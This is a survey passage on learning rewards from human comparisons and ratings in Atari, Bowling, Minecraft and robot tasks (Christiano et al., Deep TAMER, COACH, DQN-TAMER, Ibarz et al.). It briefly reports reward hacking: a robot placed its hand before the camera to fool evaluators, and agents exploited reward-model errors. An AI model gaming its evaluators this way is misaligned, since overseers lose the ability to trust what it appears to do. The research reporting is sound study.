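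The correction's effect on the pull is even more important. Suppose a trainer accidentally prefers a clip in which the agent's ship explodes. Without the correction, this mistaken label pulls on the model at nearly full strength, and pulls harder the more confident the model is. With the correction, a label that contradicts a very confident prediction has almost no pull. The drawback is that when the model is confident and wrong, the labels that could fix its error also have almost no pull.

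The earlier papers made different assumptions about mistakes. Wilson and colleagues assumed errors that follow a bell curve, which makes a mistake on a clear pair even less likely than in the Bradley–Terry model. The penalty for such a mistake grows roughly with the square of the difference. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues assumed that the trainer makes no mistakes once the difference exceeds some threshold. They let the threshold vary over time because, with a fixed threshold, one unusually bad mistake could prevent the program from finding a reward that fits everything else the trainer chose. Assuming a constant error rate solves this problem more simply.

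The correction for contractors' mistakes is crude, because it applies the same 10 per cent to every contractor, game and pair of clips. It also treats mistakes as independent of what the clips show, so it doesn't protect against a contractor who consistently misunderstands the rules of a game. Christiano and colleagues reported no experiment without the correction or with a different percentage, so it isn't clear how much the correction contributed to their results.

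### Choosing comparisons and discarding old ones

The fitting program trains an *ensemble* of three reward models. Each model learns from its own random sample of the stored comparisons, so a given mistake may appear twice in one sample and not at all in another. The program puts the three outputs on a common scale and averages them to get the agent's reward.

For each model, the program also holds back a fraction $1/e$ of the data, about 37 per cent, to test how well the model predicts comparisons it hasn't trained on. A large network could memorise every wrong label, and would then do much better on its training data than on the held-back data. To limit this, the program penalises large weights and adjusts the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

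The ensemble also helps to decide which clips to show. The program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs from the agent's latest play, has each model predict the trainer's choice, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three models predict that the trainer will choose clip 1 with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair is a strong candidate. If all three predict 0.5, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair, although the trainer's answer would be just as hard to predict. The aim is to use the trainer's time on pairs where the models disagree because they lack data. Zhang and colleagues note that a program should ideally choose the pair with the greatest expected gain in information. Christiano and colleagues agree but leave this to future work.

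The average reward still needs a suitable scale. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes the size of the agent's learning steps. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05 so that they could use the same learning settings as for the real score.

An Atari run started with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained agent. The program fitted the reward model to these before the agent began to learn, because an agent that follows an untrained reward model might pick up permanent bad habits. New comparisons then arrived at a gradually falling rate, scheduled to reach half the initial rate after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million.

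From then on, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons. As the agent improves, it reaches new parts of the game, and a few new labels would have little effect among thousands of old ones. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, the first 2,500 are no longer used. Dropping them also removes judgements made when trainers may have had lower standards. Changing standards affect comparisons less than ratings, though, because the trainer judges two clips of the agent's recent play at the same time and by the same standard.

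### Results on seven Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on the seven games from the 2013 deep Q-network paper, which did not include Bowling. Each clip was 25 steps long, or about 1.7 seconds. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game, taking three to five seconds on average for each. The compared clips total 275,000 steps, about half a per cent of the 50 million steps the agent trained for. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36, based on five hours' work at the US minimum wage, and that the computing cost about $25.

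Christiano et al. compared the human labels with two alternatives. One was A2C trained on the real score. The other used *synthetic labels* from a program that always chose the clip with the higher real score, or declared a tie if the scores were equal. Synthetic labels contain no mistakes, so they show how well the method works with a trainer who judges perfectly by the score. The results for synthetic labels and for the real score are averages of three runs, but each game had only one run with human labels.

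| Game | Synthetic labels compared with the real score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider | Equal or close, with only 3,300 labels |
| Pong | Equal or close, with only 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest | Close in the end, but slower |
| Qbert | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders | Never equal, though the agent often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Never equal; the agent scored 20 points, or 50 with enough labels |
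| Enduro | Difficult to learn from either |

On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as 3,300 perfect synthetic ones, which is 40 per cent fewer.

The clearest failure was Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours. With human labels, the agent never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. The synthetic labels partly support this explanation, because they covered clips of the same length and eventually worked. The clips apparently contained enough information for a program with access to the score, but not for a person who had to interpret the action. *Learning through human feedback*, a separate account for DeepMind by Leike, Martic and Legg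 (2017), also lists Breakout as a game in which the system "failed to work at all".

In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on contractors' labels beat the one that learned from the real score. Players of this racing game score by overtaking other cars. An agent that drives at random rarely does so, which left A2C little to learn from in either the score or the synthetic labels. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. However, the agent they trained was only comparable to a deep Q-network, so the result shows that human labels can help where A2C explores badly, not that they are better than the score in general.

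Christiano and colleagues offered three possible explanations for the gap between human and synthetic labels. Contractors may have made mistakes. Different contractors working on the same run may have judged by different standards. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, so many labels may have come from a short period of training and covered only a narrow part of the game. This third explanation doesn't involve any wrong labels, and the paper's simulated-robot experiments give it some support. Progress on one robot task was irregular because a contractor had departed from the usual schedule.

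The Atari experiment can't show how much each of these contributed. Each game had only one human run, so some of the gap may be due to chance, especially since results in the robot experiments varied more when training on a learned reward than on the true one. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) later studied the effect of label errors directly, on nine games.

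In the robot experiments, human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were more useful. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a helpful hint. Part of the benefit of human feedback may therefore come from whoever writes the instructions.

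Christiano and colleagues also trained behaviours for which no score existed, and gave the feedback themselves. The simulated robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons in under an hour. The Enduro agent, trained to keep level with other cars, needed about 1,300 comparisons. It stayed almost exactly level for much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted this. An independent reproduction on GitHub, *learning from human preferences*, repeated the Enduro result with human comparisons and trained a Pong agent with synthetic ones.

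### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. Collecting all the labels at the start of training did the most damage. The reward model was then trained only on the play of an untrained agent, and captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they repeated the same sequence of shots in endless rallies. Leike and colleagues explain that, without new feedback, the model may overestimate the reward in situations no trainer has judged, and the agent then seeks those situations out. When comparisons continue during training, trainers see the endless rallies and can rate them lower.

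This only works if the trainer can recognise the problem. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This fooled the evaluators until the researchers added thick white lines to make depth easier to judge. Assuming that 10 per cent of answers are random doesn't help here, because most evaluators will make the same mistake, and training then reinforces the behaviour that fools them.

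Choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing at random on some tasks, and Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation.

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons work better than scores. They had chosen comparisons mainly because they found that people give them more consistently than absolute scores. In the test, a program supplied the true total reward of each clip, and the model learned to predict that number directly. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely, which made the numbers hard to predict. Neither method was consistently better on Atari, where they had limited each reward to between −1 and 1, so the model mostly had to predict only whether it was positive or negative. A program supplied both the scores and the comparisons, so the test did not measure how consistent people are.

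In robot tasks, single frames were much less informative than clips, and matching the same results would have required many more comparisons. Longer clips give the model more information in total, but less per frame. Very short clips save the trainer little time, because people first need a moment to understand the situation. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length beyond which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

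The Atari experiments in this series all used synthetic labels, about 5,500 per run, so they show how the parts of the method work when every label is correct. The ensemble and the penalty on large weights might matter more when some labels are wrong, since both limit the influence of individual mistakes.

### Judging only what the clip shows

Contractors first had to play the game for five minutes. They were then told to choose the clip in which better things happened and to "only decide on actions you actually witness in the clip." They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left or which level it had reached. If the agent was already dead when the clip started, they were to treat its play as average, but a clip that showed it dying was definitely bad.

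These rules fit the method because the reward model treats the value of a clip as the sum of the rewards within it, and the agent then adds up rewards over the rest of the game. If trainers gave a clip credit for what was likely to happen next, the agent would count those consequences twice. TAMER avoids the same double counting by not adding up future ratings. Ignoring lives and levels also reduces the problem of clips that start from different states.

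If one Pong clip ends just before the ball passes the opponent's paddle and another shows an uneventful rally, a contractor who follows the instructions should call them a tie, even though the agent in the first clip is about to score. In Bowling, a perfect throw would tie with a poor one if both clips ended before the ball reached the pins. The contractor could prefer a later clip in which the pins fall, but the agent would then have to connect this reward to a throw a few seconds earlier.

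People may find it hard to judge clips this way. After five minutes of Pong, a player can see that the ball is going in before it does. The contractors seem to have looked ahead at least a little in Enduro, since they rewarded progress towards overtaking before any car had been passed. Enduro was also the game in which human labels helped most. Since 2022, some researchers have argued that regret, meaning how far the play in a clip falls short of the best possible play, explains comparisons better than the sum of the clip's rewards does.

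## 2017–2018: Ratings reach Atari, and COACH disputes what they mean

Deep TAMER, by Warnell and colleagues, applied ratings to Atari in the same year that Christiano and colleagues published their work on comparisons. TAMER's weighted sum needs features designed by a programmer, such as the number of holes on a Tetris board, but an Atari agent receives only the pixels on the screen. Deep TAMER therefore replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. It keeps TAMER's assumption that a trainer's ratings come from a fixed hidden function $H(s,a)$, and its agent still takes the action with the highest predicted rating $\hat H(s,a)$.

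MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues had already disputed that assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They found that people rate the same action differently depending on how the agent has behaved before, and they developed a rival algorithm, COACH, based on this finding.

### A network small enough for 1,000 ratings

Each state consists of two Bowling screens, which together contain 51,200 pixels. A large network would need far more ratings than the roughly 1,000 in a training session to learn what matters in those images. Warnell and colleagues therefore split the network into two parts and used ratings to train only the second.

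The first part, the *encoder*, compresses the two screens into 100 numbers. It learns to do this before the trainer arrives, as one half of an *autoencoder*. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original screens from the 100 numbers. Training adjusts both halves to minimise the average squared error

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert s_i - g(f(s_i)) \rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the decoder and $s_1,\dots,s_M$ are screens from an agent that acts at random in a simulator. This requires no human judgements. Afterwards the program discards the decoder and never changes the encoder's 76,035 parameters again.

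The second part takes the 100 numbers as input and has two layers of 16 units each, followed by one output for each of the four actions. It has only about 2,000 parameters. When the program learns from a rating, it corrects the output for the action the agent took. The other outputs change only because they share the two 16-unit layers.

An encoder trained this way keeps whatever helps redraw the screen, which may not be what a trainer cares about. A bowling ball covers few pixels, so leaving it out of the redrawn screen would add little to the squared error. The encoder has also seen only screens from random play. In Bowling these look much like a good player's screens, but in a game with later levels they might not.

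### Crediting a throw three seconds later

Like TAMER, Deep TAMER uses a delay distribution to calculate the probability $w$ that a rating refers to a given step. It then uses a different loss, which it computes for each step separately:

$$\ell = w\,\big[\hat H(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

Suppose an approval of 1 covers three steps with weights of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. TAMER's loss is zero whenever the weighted sum of the three predictions is 1, for example if the predictions are 4, 0 and 0. Deep TAMER's loss is zero only if all three predictions are 1. Warnell and colleagues thought the new loss better reflects the idea that a rating applies to individual actions, but they didn't test it separately from their other changes.

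As a side effect of the new loss, the best prediction for an action in a given state is now the weighted average of all the ratings that followed it, including those meant for nearby actions. If a trainer praises a good throw, standing still while the ball rolls also gets a high predicted rating. This does little harm in Bowling, where the player can do little at that point except perhaps add spin. In a faster game, good and bad actions in quick succession could get similar predicted ratings.

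The choice of delay distribution matters a great deal. Take a step that lasts 0.05 seconds and happens three seconds before the trainer presses a key. Under a uniform distribution between 0.28 and 4.0 seconds, its weight is

$$\frac{0.05}{4.0 - 0.28} \approx 0.013$$

Warnell and colleagues also give the lower limit as 0.2 seconds in another part of their paper, but the weight is still about 0.013. The alternative was the gamma distribution that Knox and colleagues had proposed. With a shape of 2.0 and a scale of 0.28, the weight of the same step is about

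$$\frac{3}{0.28^2}\,e^{-3/0.28} \times 0.05 \approx 0.00004$$

which is more than 300 times smaller.

Three seconds is a typical delay in Bowling, where trainers tended to wait 2 to 4 seconds for the pins to fall. The uniform distribution assigns about 54 per cent of the credit to that period, and the gamma distribution about 0.6 per cent. The gamma distribution therefore assigns nearly all the credit for a good throw to the time when the ball was reaching the pins and the agent was usually doing nothing.

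In a small study by Warnell and colleagues, nine people trained agents with the uniform distribution and eight with the gamma distribution, and the uniform distribution gave better results. A suitable delay distribution seems to depend on when the game reveals the result of an action as well as on how fast people react. But the uniform distribution is imprecise. Each rating covers about 74 steps, of which perhaps a handful decided how the throw went, so it takes many ratings to identify the steps that mattered.

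### Using each rating more than once

TAMER learns from each rating once. Deep TAMER stores every rating, together with all the steps inside its delay window, in a *feedback replay buffer*, and learns from it repeatedly. The program updates the network on two occasions:

1. When a new rating arrives, it makes one update from that rating alone, so that the trainer sees an immediate effect.
2. Every 10 time steps, it draws a few old ratings at random from the buffer and makes an update from them and their steps.

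Trainers gave about one rating every 25 steps, so 100 steps of play led to about four updates from new ratings, in addition to ten from the buffer. A 15-minute session has about 18,000 steps, enough for about 1,800 updates from the buffer.

The buffer has no size limit, so in the last minute of training Deep TAMER is as likely to reuse a rating from the first minute as a recent one. Unlike TAMER and the method of Christiano and colleagues, it therefore doesn't phase out old judgements as trainers' standards change.

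### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents with experimenters supervising. Each first played two full games of Bowling, to get familiar with it and to give Warnell and colleagues a measure of their skill. They then practised giving ratings for 10 minutes and could ask questions. The experimenter then reset the agent, and the trainer taught it from scratch for 15 minutes. Another nine people followed the same procedure with the original TAMER.

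After 7 minutes, the average Deep TAMER agent scored more than the average trainer. After 15 minutes, it also beat the professional game tester's average of about 155 points. Six of the nine agents outscored their own trainers, and the other three matched them.

None of the other methods came close. The original TAMER learned nothing useful, which Warnell and colleagues attribute to its linear model, since a weighted sum of pixels can't represent a trainer's opinion of a throw. They also ran Double DQN, a refinement of the deep Q-network, and A3C, a close relative of the A2C algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used. Both learn from the score, and neither learned a useful policy in 15 minutes. Recent algorithms of this kind had published scores of 35 to 70, even after days of training. Deep TAMER also beat the best earlier result, which came from a deep Q-network that learned partly from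 recordings of human play. Warnell and colleagues conclude that ratings have an advantage over demonstrations when people find a task hard to perform but easy to judge.

The 15-minute figure excludes the practice session and the simulated play used to train the encoder. The comparison with TAMER changes the encoder, network, loss and buffer together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Warnell and colleagues describe their agents as capable of "*super-human* performance", but they compared them with one professional tester and nine people who had played two games each.

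More importantly for the question of noise, the experiment covered only Bowling, and its nine trainers had practised and could ask for help. Deep TAMER evidently tolerated whatever errors they made, but nobody counted those errors or added wrong ratings on purpose.

In their paper on *CREW*, a software platform for this kind of research, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) criticised such small samples, noting that most earlier studies had fewer than ten participants, and usually fewer than five. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people with no training in the tasks and used a modified Deep TAMER as one of their baselines. But their version of Bowling was easier to learn, because the agent chose the ball's starting position, the point at which to steer it and the direction, and got a reward for the fallen pins after each roll. This removed both the long series of actions within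 a roll and the delayed reward for strikes.

### Rating a dog that improves

Researchers had noticed before 2017 that trainers give fewer ratings as an agent improves. Trainers might be taking the agent's current policy into account, or they might be getting tired. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations.

They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, labeled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour,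 and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

The dog did not actually learn anything. It followed a fixed script for three runs, and in the last run it always behaved like an alright dog. Participants therefore saw exactly the same first step in the last run, after different histories:

| First two runs | Last run | Mean rating of its first step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 |
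| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad before, and to punish it otherwise. Fatigue can't explain this, because everyone had watched the same number of runs. If a single function $H(s,a)$ produced the ratings, all three groups should have given roughly the same rating.

### Praise as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a rating behaves like the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$, which compares an action with what the agent usually does in that state. For simplicity, suppose a throw in bowling is worth the number of pins it knocks down. When the agent nearly always rolls the ball into the gutter, a throw that knocks down seven pins has an advantage of about +7. Once the agent nearly always knocks down all ten, the same throw has an advantage of about −3. The advantage of a strike falls from about +10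 to about 0 as the agent improves.

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers learn to give feedback in this way. They reward an imperfect action while it is still an improvement and punish it later, give stronger feedback for bigger changes, and stop rewarding what the animal already does reliably. A trainer who can stop giving rewards doesn't have to press a key for every correct action.

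The dog experiment clearly shows that ratings depend on past behaviour. The advantage predicts that their sign can change with that behaviour, but it doesn't fit all three average ratings. A dog that has been alright throughout does what it usually does, so the advantage of its step is zero, yet people gave that step an average rating of −18.3. A dog that has got worse should receive the harshest ratings, but these were no harsher than the steady dog's. Perhaps participants were frustrated that the steady dog ignored their earlier feedback.

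### How COACH learns

COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, such as A2C, the *actor* is the policy and the *critic* is a program that estimates the advantage of each action. COACH puts the trainer in the critic's place. If the policy $\pi$ has parameters $\theta$ and the trainer gives the rating $f$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

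where $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action $a$ more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, punishment moves it the opposite way, and silence ($f = 0$) leaves it unchanged. COACH has no reward model.

For example, suppose the bowling agent has one preference number per action and chooses among actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{preference}}$. At first, each of the four actions has a probability of 25 per cent. If the agent moves up, the trainer approves and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the preference for up rises by 0.075 and each of the others falls by 0.025. The probability of up increases to about 27 per cent. If the agent already moves up 95 per cent of the time, the same approval raises the preference by only 0.005, so the agent loses very little when the trainer stops praising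 reliable behaviour.

If the ratings equal the advantage on average, the expected update is the same as in a standard policy-gradient algorithm, which converges to a local optimum. The proof requires only that the average rating be $Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$, where $v(s)$ can be any number that doesn't depend on the action. This condition still holds if the trainer makes random errors that average out, or adds the same bonus to every action in a state. It fails if the trainer consistently dislikes spin and rates it lower than its value justifies.

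To deal with delay, COACH assumes that a rating refers to the situation a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running total of recent gradients in which older ones count for less and less:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}{\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

Here $d$ is the delay in steps and $\lambda$ determines how quickly old actions lose their influence. In a robot experiment with about 30 steps a second, MacGlashan and colleagues set $d$ to 6 steps, or 0.2 seconds. For ordinary ratings of +1 and −1 they used $\lambda = 0.95$, so an action's share of the credit halves about every 0.45 seconds. The trainer could also give a special rating of +4 to reward a whole sequence of actions. For that rating they used $\lambda = 0.9999$, so the share takes almost four minutes to halve.

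### Three algorithms and three kinds of feedback

Each algorithm works best when its assumption about feedback is correct. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with simulated trainers on a small grid, where the agent had to reach a goal without crossing six forbidden cells. They ran every combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
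| Points for the goal and the forbidden cells only | Learned well | Sometimes failed to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
| Fixed rating for each action | Went in circles to avoid finishing | Learned well | Slightly worse than TAMER |
| Advantage over the current policy | Failed in 14 per cent of runs | No improvement in 29 per cent of runs | Best of the three |

The failures in the last row persisted through 100 attempts at the task. The simulated trainers made no mistakes, and they used the agent's actual policy to compute the advantage, whereas a person has to guess the policy from the agent's behaviour. The test may also have been unfair to TAMER. Unless the published formula contains a misprint, the program added a fraction of each rating to the stored prediction, but Knox and Stone's algorithm moves the prediction *towards* the rating.

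The robot experiment shows more clearly what can go wrong with TAMER. One of the researchers trained a small wheeled robot on five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, such as following the ball or going back and forth between the two. With COACH, each behaviour took less than two minutes to train. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget old lessons when it learned new ones.

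MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to TAMER's use of ratings as targets. They first trained the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid key presses that added up to a large rating, and then to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer approved with a single key press, it began moving forward. Suppose the predicted ratings were 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. A rating of 1 would pull the first prediction down towards 1, and the robot would move once that prediction fell below 3. In COACH, any approval makes the approved action more likely.

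### What this means for Deep TAMER

Deep TAMER also uses ratings as targets, and its buffer mixes ratings from all stages of training. If ratings measure advantage, this mixing can put actions in the wrong order. At any one moment, the advantages in a given state rank the actions correctly because they all subtract the same state value. But a trainer rates different actions at different times. The trainer gives most ratings of a seven-pin throw early, when it is a big improvement, and many ratings of a strike late, when strikes are routine. If the seven-pin throw averages +5 and the strike averages +2, the agent would prefer the seven-pin throw.

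The way people use the keys probably reduces this problem. A trainer who loses interest in strikes may stop rating them, and a program that ignores missing ratings then keeps its earlier high prediction. A seven-pin throw that earned approval early and disapproval later gets a middling prediction, correctly below the strike's. The risk comes from trainers who give familiar successes weaker praise instead of none, as in the robot example.

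Bowling also gives trainers a fixed standard to judge by. Deep TAMER's trainers waited to see how many pins fell, and someone who rates throws by that number is applying a nearly fixed function $H$. Warnell and colleagues did not report whether their trainers became stricter, and they did not compare Deep TAMER with COACH. Their result shows that a fixed rating function was good enough for 15 minutes of one game. It doesn't contradict the finding that people's ratings can depend on what the agent did before.

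In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for a method that either works with all types of feedback or infers which type the trainer is giving. COACH doesn't fully work with all types. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally with policy feedback, reward feedback and even advantage feedback. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges with all three.

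### Deep COACH

The original COACH used hand-made image features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) gave it a neural network and compared the new version, Deep COACH, with Deep TAMER. Deep COACH adopts from Deep TAMER an encoder that is trained on random play and then kept fixed, and a buffer of old feedback. Each entry in the buffer is a *window* of up to 10 steps that ends with a rating.

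Reusing old ratings is awkward for an algorithm that assumes ratings depend on the current policy. Arumugam and colleagues multiply each step's gradient by the action's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability when the trainer saw it. If the probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.5, the step counts double. This corrects for the change in how often the agent takes the action but leaves the rating itself unchanged, so praise for an early improvement remains praise even if the trainer would now disapprove.

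A second addition, *entropy regularisation*, rewards the policy for keeping the probabilities of its actions close together. The agent always takes the most probable action, so when the probabilities are close, a few ratings can change what it does. Arumugam and colleagues wanted trainers to see a quick response so that they wouldn't give up. They also wanted to prevent a few mistaken early ratings from committing the agent to bad behaviour. They assumed that most of a trainer's ratings are consistent.

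They tested the algorithm in the three-dimensional game Minecraft, in a room with a gold block in the middle. One task was to walk to the block, and the other was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned both within 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 ratings. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed a substantial number of ratings before its behaviour changed. On the second task it stopped frequently, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. It sometimes got stuck turning left and right, because the delay windows of successive ratings overlapped and each turn received credit meant for the other.

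The trainers gave Deep COACH fewer ratings as it improved, as the theory predicts. However, they were two of the paper's researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked and that they could stop praising it. Most of their early ratings were negative, unlike those of Knox and Stone's trainers. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with inexperienced trainers to future work.

### When the trainer leaves

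Deep TAMER and COACH both ignore the game's score, so the agent has nothing to learn from once the trainer stops. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined Deep TAMER with a deep Q-network. Their agent learns two separate functions. $\hat Q$ predicts the discounted return from the environment reward, and $\hat H$ predicts the trainer's rating. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

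$$\alpha_q \hat Q(s,a) + \alpha_h \hat H(s,a)$$

Both weights start at 1. The program multiplies $\alpha_h$ by 0.9999 at every step, so the trainer's influence halves about every 7,000 steps and eventually disappears. The method resembles the action biasing of Knox and Stone's TAMER+RL, except that both functions are neural networks trained at the same time.

Arakawa and colleagues tested the method with a simulated trainer that had several human weaknesses. Its feedback could only be "good" or "bad", and it arrived immediately with a probability of 0.3, one step late with 0.6, and two steps late with 0.1. The learning program wasn't given these probabilities and treated all three delays as equally likely. The simulated trainer also gave no feedback at random times, and in some experiments it stopped permanently after 30 episodes.

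In the first task, Maze, the agent had to find a goal five squares away on an 8-by-8 grid with walls. In the second, Taxi, it had to pick up a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid and deliver them somewhere else. The trainer approved of every move that brought the agent closer to its current target and disapproved of other moves. Arakawa and colleagues compared four algorithms: DQN, Deep TAMER, DQN-TAMER, and a DQN that added the ratings to the environment reward. They averaged 30 runs of each, after leaving out extreme results.

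In Maze, adding the ratings to the reward made DQN learn faster, but only without delays. Rare feedback slowed all the methods that used it, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. When the trainer left after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the environment reward and did best in both Maze and Taxi.

In these experiments, randomness affected whether and when the trainer responded, but never whether the response was "good" or "bad". The trainer did make one kind of systematic error. It ignored walls when it measured distance, so it disapproved when the agent correctly moved away from the goal to get around one. DQN-TAMER can recover from this mistaken advice as $\alpha_h$ shrinks, but Arakawa and colleagues did not study this effect separately.

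They came closer to testing wrong ratings in a demonstration with a toy car in a real maze. A camera watched a person's face, and a neural network translated happy expressions into +1 and negative ones, such as anger or disgust, into −1. It got the sign wrong about 15 per cent of the time, and the car still learned to find its way. If these errors are independent of what the car is doing, an action that always pleases the person gets an average rating of $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7$ instead of 1, and one that always displeases them gets −0.7. The actions keep the same ranking, but the agent needs more ratings to learn it. The errors wouldn't average out if they depended on what the car was doing, for example if the person frowned in concentration whenever it approached a difficult corner.

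## 2018: Label errors and exploited rewards in nine Atari games

In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues, a group at DeepMind and OpenAI that included three of the researchers behind the 2017 comparison method, directly studied mistakes in human feedback. Christiano and colleagues could only guess why contractors' comparisons worked less well than synthetic ones, and Warnell and colleagues never counted their trainers' mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues estimated how often contractors chose the wrong clip and deliberately added wrong answers to synthetic labels. They also trained new agents on finished reward models and found that some agents exploited the models' errors.

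### Demonstrations before comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues wanted to fix two weaknesses of comparisons. An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, which leaves the trainer with nothing useful to compare. Comparisons also provide little information, by their estimate a few hundred bits per hour of the trainer's time. To address both problems, they added *demonstrations*, recordings of an expert game tester playing each game three to nine times.

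The agent learns by deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), an extension of the deep Q-network. DQfD adds a penalty that applies only to the tester's recorded steps:

$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(s,a) + m(a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the tester's action, and the margin $m(a)$ is 0 for that action and 1 for every other. If the tester's action has a Q-value of 5 and the best alternative has 4.5, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty falls to 0 when the Q-value of the tester's action is at least 1 higher than the best alternative's.

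Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent learns to imitate the tester from the recordings alone.
2. The agent plays, and the trainer compares 500 pairs of clips from its play.
3. The program fits a reward model to these comparisons. The agent then trains on the recordings again, this time with predicted rewards.
4. The agent plays 100,000 steps, the trainer compares some new clips, and the program updates the reward model. This step repeats 500 times, for a total of 50 million steps.

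The program keeps the tester's steps in memory permanently, but only the latest million of the agent's own. It computes a step's reward with the current model each time it draws the step from memory, rather than storing the reward, so correcting the model also changes what the agent learns from old play.

The reward model uses the same formula and clip length as in 2017, and the same assumption that 10 per cent of answers are random. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because choosing pairs by the models' disagreement did no better than choosing at random and slowed the updates. They also kept every comparison instead of only the latest 3,000.

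In some experiments the program also generated *automatic labels* by pairing each clip from the first batch with a random clip of the tester's play and labelling the tester's clip as better. The 500 initial pairs contain 1,000 clips, so this gives 1,000 extra labels without any work for the trainer. Some are bound to be wrong, because a random 1.7 seconds of expert play may show nothing happening. The labels also reflect the tester's weaknesses. In Breakout, the tester never tunnelled behind the wall of bricks, and automatic labels lowered the agent's score.

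### Human and synthetic labels on nine games

Six of the nine games came from the 2017 experiments. Ibarz and colleagues left out Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore a lot before it scores. They compared four schedules of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. The full schedule takes a person about nine hours at their estimate of 750 comparisons an hour.

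Most experiments used synthetic labels and were run three times. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning supplied the human labels for runs on the two longest schedules. These human-labeled runs used demonstrations but no automatic labels.

The table compares average scores on the full schedule. The "learned reward" agents trained on synthetic and automatic labels. The "real score" agents were DQfD agents that received the game's own reward. The last column compares human labels with synthetic labels, with no automatic labels in either case.

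| Game | Tester | Learned reward | Real score | Human labels compared with synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | Better |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | Clearly worse |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | Similar |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | Similar |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | Clearly worse |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | Clearly worse |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | Similar |
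| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | Similar |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | Similar |

Agents trained on the real score usually did better, but they received a reward at every step, whereas the comparisons covered at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.7 per cent.

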